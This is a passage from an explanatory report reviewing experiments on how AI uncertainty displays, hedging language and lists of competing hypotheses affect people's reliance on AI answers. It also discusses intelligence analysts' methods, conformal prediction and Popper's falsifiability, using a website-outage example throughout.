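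By 2024, stated uncertainty had changed users' reliance on AI but not their accuracy in one careful experiment, and had improved both in another. The newer experiments help explain why the results differ.

### One score, many scores or shaded words

A chatbot's answer can contain several claims, some much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it matters where in the answer the uncertainty appears. They gave eight hard yes-or-no medical questions to 192 people in the United States, nearly all with a degree and none working in medicine. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, and could open the answer's links or search Google on the same page before deciding. Four of the eight answers were right.

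Everyone read the same answers. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty, and three other groups of 48 each saw a different display:

- **Whole answer:** a bar with a single percentage, which the model had stated when asked.
- **Each reasoning step:** a diagram that connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each.
- **Each word:** red shading, which was darker for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

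| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

These figures are the statistical estimates in the paper's text. Its results table differs somewhat, for example giving 47.2% instead of 51.7% for the share of wrong answers that users accepted when they saw no display.

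Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI answers from 67.4% to 73.0%. Acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so people became more trusting but not more selective. The hedge in the worked example had the opposite effect. This increase in trust may be because a model gives most of its words a high probability, so most of the text, possibly including false claims, is left unshaded and may look safe.

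The step-by-step diagram had a different effect. People who saw it opened links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI answer more often. But they agreed with it no more than the group without a display did, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

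The size of the fall in clicks is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper also reports click rates in the diagram group of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which cannot average to 31.8%.

The single percentage had no significant effect on agreement or checking, although it too lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays made the final answers more accurate. This is more discouraging than the 2020 result because the questions had only two possible answers, so participants only had to recognize that an answer was wrong to know the right one.

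One likely reason is that the researchers deliberately used uncertainty figures like those ordinary systems provide, which often understate the uncertainty. The answers were also hard to check. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and felt very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because each display had its own layout and method of calculating uncertainty. With groups of 48, it could also have missed a small change in accuracy. The rise in agreement with shaded words only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested about ten outcomes, so that result needs replication.

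### When the hedge lands on the wrong answer

A system that hedges only some of its answers needs to hedge the right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tested how much this matters, using the image task in which GPT-4.1 was overconfident. In the task, a person describes a puzzle piece and the model picks one from 24, some of which look alike. Participants, who were 210 British adults, viewed recorded exchanges from the point of view of the describer, who could not see which piece the model had picked. They said whether they would accept the model's pick, undo it, ask the model to explain or give a clearer instruction. Only 36% of the picks were right.

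One group read only the model's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. A second group also read a precise description of the chosen piece. Two more groups read the message and description, with hedges added to some of the descriptions. For one of these groups, the researchers used the answer key to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they added a hedge wherever the model's stated probabilities were spread over many pieces, a method a real system could also use.

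| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| Description, with hedges placed by answer key | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges placed by model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |
| Original message and a view of the puzzle board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 |

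When hedges were in the right places, people who couldn't see the board were about as selective as people who could. Accepted errors fell from 78% to 36%, but only half of that drop came from the hedges. The other half came from the description, which let people compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for.

The realistic hedges did much worse. They appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% were on wrong moves, compared with about 64% if they had been placed at random. On this set of moves, the model's uncertainty was no better than guessing at separating right from wrong. People still took the hedges seriously, and when a right move was hedged, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

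The hedges also seem to have changed how people read the messages without them. Participants accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves in the group that saw descriptions but no hedges. The difference is small and could be chance, but it suggests a risk in hedging selectively, because people may take a missing warning as a sign that the answer is safe.

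Realistic hedges were significantly worse than ideal ones. The evidence that they were worse than no hedges is weaker, because the difference between the 10-point and 22-point gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

Participants only said what they would do, so the experiment did not measure final accuracy, but the worked example allows a rough estimate. If people could correct a rejected move 40% of the time, adding the ideal hedges to the descriptions would raise the number of correct results from 42 to 47 per 100. With the same acceptance rates but 80% of the moves right, the number would fall from 73 to 72. People would probably behave differently with a more accurate system, but hedges that help when a system makes many errors may do little when it is usually right.

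Stated uncertainty can lead people to worse decisions when the system is confident and wrong. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) gives results for 15 medical cases that people classified as cancer or benign, alone and with AI help. People did better with the system's help on all 12 cases it got right, and worse on the three it got wrong. On their own, people recognised one of those three as cancer 86% of the time. The system classified it as benign with 94% confidence, and with that advice people were right only 46% of the time.

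Averaged over the 15 cases, people were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with help, while the system was right in 80% of cases. The system's confidence was 94%, 82% and 64% for its three errors, and at least 76% for every right answer. A warning whenever confidence fell below 70% would have flagged one error and raised no false alarms. But only 12% of people got that case right on their own, so few could have used the warning.

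### What people make of a hedge, and of its absence

The wording used to express confidence strongly affects whether people accept an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". A developer can therefore get almost any acceptance rate by choosing the phrase. For people to rely more on the answers that are more likely to be right, the phrase also has to depend on how likely each answer is to be right.

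The same wording can affect people's reliance on AI differently in another language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) showed people hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose between relying on the answer and looking it up themselves. The study recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese who also spoke English, and each person judged 30 openings in each of their two languages. Because the same people judged both languages, differences between national groups can't explain the results.

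When an answer opened with an expression of strong confidence, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, likely because Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge signals less doubt. GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese. When the researchers had it include an expression of confidence in every answer, 59% of the expressions in Japanese were weak, while 96% of those in English were moderate or strong. A rule requiring a hedge would be easy to satisfy in Japanese, but the hedge would discourage reliance less than it would in English.

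Rathi and colleagues combined people's reliance on strongly worded answers with the share of such answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, the calculated risk of overreliance was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The error rates came from exam questions, while the reliance rates came from a separate test with geography questions. No participant saw a complete answer, so the experiment shows how people respond to wording but not whether they would have noticed that a particular answer was wrong.

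People seem to treat plain statements as confident ones. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on answers with no expression of confidence than on emphatic ones. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They asked 304 Americans to rate the strength of their belief from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response, which is a finer measure than whether people accepted an answer. Each person judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. The responses were hedged, plain or emphatic, and either brief or full of citations and statistics.

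On average, beliefs moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Plain responses made people significantly more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses did not make them significantly more likely to do so. More detail also made people more likely to change sides, whatever the tone. Recording only the final choice would have missed the people who kept their opinion but held it less firmly.

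In the factual part of this experiment, the AI response was always right, and reading it raised the share of correct judgments from 63% to 80%. Hedging could therefore only do harm in that part, by making people less likely to reach the correct judgment. Over both parts, people moved away from the AI position 22.7% of the time after a hedged response and 17.6% after a plain one. The results measure the harm of hedging right answers, which is the larger side of the calculation in the worked example. They provide no evidence on the benefit of hedging, since there were no false answers.

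Expressing uncertainty can also help users. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xu and colleagues in which suitably expressed uncertainty led to better task performance and more trust than very low or very high confidence did. But if people read unhedged text as confident, a developer who adds hedges to some answers also needs good reason to be confident in the others.

### Does the user know better?

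People who doubt an answer need a better one to replace it with. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so those who stuck to their own answers were usually making a mistake. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had the same difficulty.

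To decide whether to accept an AI system's answer, a user needs to compare the system's chance of being right with their own, and a confidence score gives only the first. A score of 70% is a reason to accept the answer if the user would be right half the time, but a reason to reject it if the user would be right nine times in ten. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared showing only the AI's confidence with designs that also estimated how likely the user was to be right on each case. In several types of case, including some in which the AI recommendation was wrong, people who saw only the AI's confidence made significantly worse decisions than people who used some of the other designs. The difference was not significant where the AI was more likely to be right than the person. In those cases deferring is the sensible choice anyway, so an estimate of the user's own chances adds little.

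The problem goes beyond uncertainty displays. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) states that 70% of human–AI teams underperform. It cites a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Stated uncertainty could reverse this only if people outperform the AI in some cases and the stated uncertainty directs them to those cases.

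Specialists are more likely than other users to be right without an AI's advice, so they may gain more from a good qualifier and lose more from a confident error. Most participants in the experiments described here were online workers answering questions outside their own field, so the results probably underestimate how much a good qualifier could help a specialist. A radiologist who would be right nine times in ten after rejecting an AI reading is above the 80% threshold in the worked example, and could gain even from a hedge that is poorly matched to the AI's errors. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research on breast cancer care among the evidence that the effect of stated uncertainty depends on the user's background. The results for crowdworkers are therefore a poor basis for predicting what would happen in a clinic or an intelligence agency, in either direction.

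### Is the answer easy to check?

People without specialist knowledge can still be selective about relying on an AI's answer if they can check it. *Show me the evidence* tested this with 208 people who judged eight claims each. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of the labels were wrong. Participants had two source documents beside each label and chose whether to use the label or do more research.

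One group also read an explanation of the label. A second read an explanation of the uncertainty, which pointed to source passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and described how they raised or lowered the system's certainty. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation. The third group saw only the label and the percentage, restated in a sentence.

| Explanation | Right labels used | Wrong labels used | Gap (points) |
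|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 |
| Of the label | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 |

The explanation of uncertainty made no significant difference to how often people used the labels or how well they distinguished correct labels from incorrect ones. Some participants found the explanation confusing. The sources may also have made it unnecessary. Among people with no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% in the other two groups. People without an explanation apparently read the sources instead and ended up equally selective.

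People followed the certainty percentages, using 63% of the labels with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the percentages didn't indicate whether a label was right, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that right and wrong labels were equally common at both levels. People could still tell right labels from wrong ones fairly well, most likely because of the sources. Since every group saw the percentages, we can't tell from this experiment whether accurate ones would have helped.

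Sun (2026), one of the researchers, reprints this experiment as a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. Sun also warns that a clear and persuasive explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and can then give people unwarranted confidence. An explanation of uncertainty can fail in the same way if it cites a conflict between two sources when that conflict had little to do with the model's percentage.

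Access to sources does not always lead to better decisions. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people had links and a search engine for the medical questions, yet they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. They had to find and interpret medical information on the open web, and some of the links were broken. The fact-checkers, by contrast, were given two relevant documents and had up to five minutes for each claim.

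## Does showing competing hypotheses stop people settling on the first?

Intelligence analysts have had a formal method for weighing competing hypotheses since the 1970s. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), devised the *analysis of competing hypotheses* to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for an explanation one already holds. The method became widely known through his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA in 1999. In its chapter on the method, Heuer calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that a US government handbook from 2009 also calls the method highly effective but cites no evidence.

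The version that agencies now teach has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses. No two should be able to be true together, and ideally one of them must be.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Go along one row at a time, rating how well that evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
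4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings only. The hypothesis with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine it.

Suppose the engineer in the outage example knows that the website slowed down sharply before it failed, and that it failed at night. The slowdown fits an attack but counts against a configuration error and a hardware fault, so each of those gets −1. Any of the three could happen at night, so the engineer removes that row. The attack scores 0 and the others score −1, which makes the attack the most likely cause, but the scores don't show how likely it is.

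### The same evidence under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule does give a probability, but it needs two numbers for each hypothesis. The *prior* is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence came in, and the *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The rule multiplies the two and divides by the total for all the hypotheses:

probability after the evidence = (prior × likelihood) / sum of (prior × likelihood) over all hypotheses

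| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of a slowdown | Product | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 43% |
| Configuration error | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 36% |
| Hardware fault | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 21% |

Out of every 100 outages, 20 are attacks, 50 are configuration errors and 30 are hardware faults. Of these, 12 attacks, 10 configuration errors and 6 hardware faults begin with a slowdown. That makes 28 outages with a slowdown, of which 12 (43%) are attacks. A slowdown is three times as common in attacks as in other outages, but an outage that begins with one is still more likely to have another cause, because only 20 of the 100 are attacks.

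Both methods rank the attack first, but Heuer's would do so even if attacks were very rare. If attacks caused only 2% of outages, configuration errors 60% and hardware faults 38%, the probability of an attack given the same slowdown would be about 6%, but the ratings in Heuer's table would not change. An engineer could add "attacks are rare" as another row, but the method includes no guidance on how much weight to give it.

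Heuer's method also ignores evidence in a hypothesis's favour. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Because only negative ratings count, the second wins by −1 to −2, although almost nothing supports it. The rule has some appeal because a fact that fits one explanation often fits several others, but Step 4 has already removed the facts that fit all of them equally. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of Popper, who wrote about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Evidence rarely refutes a claim about one event so conclusively. For example, a slowdown is unusual for a hardware fault, but 6 of the 28 outages that began with a slowdown were hardware faults.

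Neither method prevents an analyst from counting the same fact twice. If two monitoring tools report the same slowdown and the engineer treats the reports as independent, Bayes' rule raises the probability of an attack from 43% to 69%. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites an experiment in which users of Heuer's method made this mistake, more so when the overlap was easier to see.

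### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative trial of the method, which involved 50 analysts on a training course at a British intelligence organisation. They had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, learned the method in a half-day session and then used it on a test problem. The others solved the same problem however they liked and had the training afterwards.

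The problem was about a man from an invented region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts knew twelve facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each was in every tribe. If the facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda, 31% to the Dengo, 15% to the Bango and 8% to the Acanda. Even the best answer was more likely to be wrong than right, as in the outage example.

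Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave at the end, so the two papers report a single trial.

| | Used Heuer's method | Used any method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve facts as evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered which facts told the tribes apart | 80% | 32% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Named the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
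| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

Trained analysts examined the evidence more thoroughly than untrained ones but reached the right answer about as often. Their ratings of how useful each fact was were also much closer to a mathematical measure of usefulness, with an average correlation of 0.68 against 0.17. So the method taught them to recognize which facts distinguish between hypotheses, but this didn't improve their probability estimates. One likely reason is that few of them used the population shares, which mattered a lot in this problem. The difference in average error between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.14). With about 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to rule out that the method raises the share of right answers by 20 percentage points or more.

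Adjusting the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes to add up to 100% helped more than the training. Software can do this by making the smallest change needed, such as subtracting 5 points from each figure when an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. The correction cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, and averaging everyone's corrected figures cut it to 9. Much of the gain from averaging comes from cancelling out extreme answers, and random numbers improved by a similar amount. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the correct one, which it didn't do for random numbers.

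### What defenders of the method say

Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the trial followed Step 5 of the method and counted just the evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues accept that the method as Heuer designed it still needs a test. That is a fair defence of Heuer, but a weaker defence of a rule requiring the method, because such a rule would produce whatever people do after the training. Ignoring Step 5 may even have been sensible. Britain's own defence intelligence handbook also departs from it, and has analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores.

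Another defence of the method is that Heuer meant it to rank hypotheses, not to give them exact probabilities. Mandel and colleagues checked the rankings and found no significant difference between the groups. A 2017 review by Coulthart judged the method effective and its evidence base highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the earlier studies were small or lacked a suitable comparison group. In one of those studies, of 24 people, the method reduced confirmation bias only among those without experience of analysis.

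Defenders also object that real intelligence doesn't come as exact percentages from people guaranteed to tell the truth. To address this, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which either a gang member or a street artist had painted some graffiti. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. Participants who used Heuer's method did no better than those who used none on several tests of whether their probabilities were consistent with each other and with their own reading of the evidence. They also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one. The design couldn't measure accuracy, and the participants weren't analysts, so the study answers only part of the objection.

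In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues tested the method on 191 law students. The students read about a criminal suspect and chose which questions to investigate. Both those taught the method and those given only general information about biases preferred questions that could clear the suspect. The students showed little confirmation bias for the method to reduce, and only about a third of those taught the method said they used its table.

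Heuer also recommended the method because it leaves a record of what an analyst considered, and he later claimed that it helps colleagues find where they disagree. These may be good reasons to use it even if it doesn't improve accuracy. But the record is less useful if the conclusion doesn't follow from it, and in the British trial, 9 of the 25 trained analysts gave final answers that didn't match their own tables.

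None of this settles whether showing people several hypotheses is better than showing them one. The trial is evidence against Heuer's way of scoring a list of hypotheses, but both groups in the tribe problem saw all four, so it didn't test what happens when people never see the list.

### Lists that a model writes

A prediction set lists the alternatives for people, so they don't have to fill in a table. The conformal method makes the list shorter when the model is more confident. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such lists in a preregistered trial, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They recruited 450 people online, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three kinds of help.

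In one task, people named an everyday object photographed from an odd angle and shown for about a fifth of a second. In another, they picked the emotion in a Reddit comment. In the third, they read a sentence from Wikipedia and said what kind of thing a name in it referred to, such as a company or a sports team. People got no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal list of varying length. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often, and told people how often that was.

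| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Conformal list contained the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of the conformal list | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain in people's accuracy over no help (standard deviations) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain over the fixed list of three (standard deviations) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

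People did better with the conformal lists than with the fixed lists or no help on every task. The result is fairly strong because it held in three independent groups. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with fixed lists of three.

The gain was largest when the list had only one answer, so competing hypotheses explain less of it than the paper's title might suggest. Conformal lists could contain a single answer when the model was confident, whereas the fixed lists always added two wrong answers. The trial therefore shows that people do better when a system leaves out alternatives it has good reason to reject. No group always saw only the model's first choice, which would have been the closest comparison to an ordinary AI answer.

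In the emotion and name tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than people with a list were. For emotions, the list contained the right answer 92% of the time, and people usually chose from it, but they often chose a wrong answer. The list also didn't show the model's ranking. In the object task, people with lists did better than the model alone, but so did people without any help. For objects on which the model did especially badly, such as buckets and bandages, the lists tended to make people less accurate.

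In a 2024 experiment by Dongping Zhang and co-workers, people labelled images with the help of a single answer, a list of fixed length or a conformal list of possible labels. On easy images, conformal lists did no better than the other two, and sometimes worse. They helped more with images unlike those the model had trained on, particularly when the lists were short. We would expect this if alternatives are useful mainly when the first answer is often wrong.

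### What to do with a list of two

Suppose the engineer gets the list "attack or configuration error", with a note that such lists contain the true cause 90% of the time. It's not obvious what to do next. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem comes from the list itself as well as from its readers.

A person with calibrated probabilities, and no other information, can multiply the cost of each mistake by its probability and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. A prediction set doesn't say how credible each item on it is, so the person has to fill that in. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways to do this, and they lead to different decisions:

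| What the engineer does with the list | Attack | Configuration error | Hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares out 90% in proportion to the priors | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| Splits everything equally between the listed causes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Applies Bayes' rule to the slowdown, without the list | 43% | 36% | 21% |

An engineer who used the priors would look for a configuration error first, while one who split the probability equally would have no reason to check one cause before another. The engineer could work out the right probabilities from records of which causes turned out to be true whenever this particular list appeared, but few users have such records.

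People who mainly want to avoid the worst outcome are an exception. They can treat every item on the list as possible and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. If ignoring a real attack would do far more harm than an unnecessary call to the security team, the engineer should make the call. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this rule is the best for that goal. They also cite interviews with clinicians who would use lists in a similar way, for example to rule out a condition that would make a treatment dangerous.

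Requiring the model to give a probability for each hypothesis, as well as listing them, could avoid most of the problem if the probabilities were calibrated. Even then, a doctor who has spoken to the patient may have information that the model lacks, and the probabilities can't reflect it.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller would have AI systems leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argued that recommending an answer and then explaining it encourages people to either accept the answer or ignore it. Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, lets people choose which hypotheses to examine and gives them the evidence for and against each. It resembles Heuer's table with the ratings already filled in, except that supporting evidence also counts.

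One way to produce such ratings is the *weight of evidence*, which compares how likely a fact is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = ln(likelihood if true / likelihood if false)

For the slowdown, the weight is ln(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10 for an attack, −0.59 for a configuration error and −0.45 for a hardware fault. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The weights leave out the prior probability of each cause, so an engineer who saw only the weights could easily become too sure of an attack. People who know their field may supply the priors themselves, but fewer than half of the British analysts in the tribe trial used the priors they were given.

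Le, Miller and colleagues tested a system of this kind in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions, and relied less on wrong AI output, than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected good advice slightly more often than people who got a recommendation. This is more direct evidence than the trials of Heuer's method, because a comparison group did get a single answer. However, the study comes from Miller's own research group, and it changed two things at once by removing the recommendation and adding evidence against each option. A rule requiring both a ranked answer and its rivals would keep the recommendation, so the result may not apply to it.

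### Lists of diagnoses and answers that disagree

Doctors already consider competing hypotheses when they make a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult published cases. The clinicians wrote a list without help, then revised it using either ordinary search tools alone or search tools plus a medical language model. Their ten-item lists contained the right diagnosis 36% of the time without help, 44% with search tools alone and 52% with the model as well.

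The model's own lists contained the right diagnosis 59% of the time, so clinicians using the model still did worse than the model alone. The model widened the range of diagnoses they considered, as a requirement for competing hypotheses should. But the right diagnosis can be tenth on a list, and the study didn't measure whether patients would have received better treatment. It also had no group that saw only the model's single best diagnosis.

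Chatbots can present alternatives less formally, by showing several answers to the same question. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues had 252 people read one or more AI-written passages. When the passages contradicted each other, people thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. The benefit was greater with two passages than with three. The contradictions apparently made people read more carefully, but reading was their task in this experiment. Someone who wants a quick answer might just take the first passage.

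### Order, length and how to divide the list

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether ranking an AI system's hypotheses cancels the benefit of showing them, but there are reasons to expect that it could. *In Google We Trust*, a 2007 eye-tracking study of web searches by Pan and colleagues, found that students favoured the results near the top even when the researchers had secretly changed the order to put less relevant ones there. However, the lack of a ranking was probably one reason why people in the emotion task did worse than the model's first choice. Showing the probabilities would at least let the engineer see that 43% is barely ahead of 36%, which a plain ranking wouldn't show.

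Longer lists seem to help less. Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with conformal lists that averaged 2.77 items instead of 2.49, with the same stated chance of containing the right answer. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. This is only weak evidence, because the difference is small and they hadn't planned the comparison. Within each version, people did worst with the longest lists, but those lists also came with the hardest comments.

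How a list divides the possibilities can matter as much as its length. In the tribe trial, analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. When the question was only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to about 100%. Psychologists call this the *unpacking effect*, in which people give a possibility more total weight when it is split into parts. A system that listed three kinds of attack and one "configuration error" could make an attack seem more likely even if the evidence stayed the same.

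Splitting a hypothesis can also change which one ranks first. If the 43% for an attack becomes 23% for a flood of traffic and 20% for a break-in, the configuration error ranks first at 36%. Both lists are correct, and which is better depends on what the engineer has to decide. If every kind of attack calls for the same security team, splitting them is misleading.

### Can models think of real alternatives?

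All of this assumes the list contains explanations worth considering. In *Before the Action*, published in July, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models can produce such explanations. They took 988 research papers, accident reports, company filings and accounts of computer failures, and removed the conclusions but kept the facts. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses and the evidence or checks that would support them. In the 363 cases about finance, computer failures and accidents, the models could give any number of hypotheses. In the other cases, which came from scientific research, the models were asked for only one.

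Another model compared the answers in pairs, judging them on criteria such as how well they fitted the facts, how much they differed from each other and how useful they would be to an investigator. The comparisons included an anonymous reference set of hypotheses drawn from the original documents. Only three models had a higher average rating than the reference set's 1,591: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1,654), Claude Opus 4.6 (1,653) and GPT-5.4 (1,631). The same three also rated higher than the reference set on computer failures, the category closest to the outage example. So the best models of early 2026 could write lists that looked at least as good as those behind real investigations, and stronger models have come out since.

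Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked thirteenth of the fifteen models, although it had tied with Opus 4.6 for the best score on *ConfidenceBench*. A model can evidently assign good probabilities to answers it is given but be poor at coming up with them itself. A regulator would have to test the two abilities separately.

The ratings measure how good the hypotheses look, not whether one of them is true. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the comparisons ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judging model, but agreement was much weaker in biomedicine than in finance. Experts and models can also share a preference for lists that read well. The benchmark doesn't report how often the real cause is on the list, which an engineer needs to know. The medical test of GPT-6 Sol gives some reason for concern, since the model never chose "None of the above" when the right diagnosis was missing.

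Zhong and colleagues also let the models use twelve techniques from intelligence analysis, including Heuer's. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, to a loss of nearly 60 for Opus 4.6, and was almost unrelated to how well a model did without the techniques. Scores fell partly because models sometimes narrowed down their candidates while working through the steps. An instruction to "use the analysis of competing hypotheses" can therefore leave the reader with fewer hypotheses, and a developer would need to check its effect on each model before relying on it.

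## What would make a falsifiability condition useful?

Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as a way to distinguish empirical science from other kinds of statement. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he requires that a scientific system can be "refuted by experience". "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this requirement because a dry day would refute it, while no weather could refute "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow".

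*Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) calls a theory falsifiable if at least one conceivable observation contradicts it, and calls such observations its potential falsifiers. The claim "An attack caused the outage" has several potential falsifiers, but "An attack may have contributed to the outage" has none.

Observations can contradict the universal laws Popper wrote about but never prove them. A claim about one outage may be provable, since the engineer might confirm an attack by finding the intruder's commands in a log. Popper's requirement to specify which observations an answer rules out still applies. But that isn't enough, because a claim can be falsifiable even if nobody ever looks for the evidence. Popper also held that a stray contrary observation isn't enough to reject a theory, and asked for an effect that others can reproduce. Nobody can rerun last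 night's outage, so the nearest substitute is a second, independent record.

### When the prediction fails but the answer survives

Suppose the AI system predicts that an attack would have left unusual traffic in the firewall log, but the log contains none. The prediction also assumed that the firewall was recording and that the attacker came in through it. Strictly, the absence of such traffic shows only that the attack explanation or one of these assumptions is false.

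The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together, never one alone. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

Popper accepted that a defender can always rescue a theory from a failed test, and he listed four ways to do it: adding an auxiliary hypothesis, changing a definition, doubting the observer or doubting the theorist's competence. His remedy was a rule that people should accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the whole theory more testable. If a firewall log shows no trace of a suspected attack, the hypothesis that the firewall wasn't recording meets this rule because it predicts a gap in the log. The hypothesis that the attacker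 was too skilled to leave traces fails because no log could then count against the attack explanation. An AI answer can make such rescues harder by stating its assumptions before anyone checks it.

### A probability survives any single outcome

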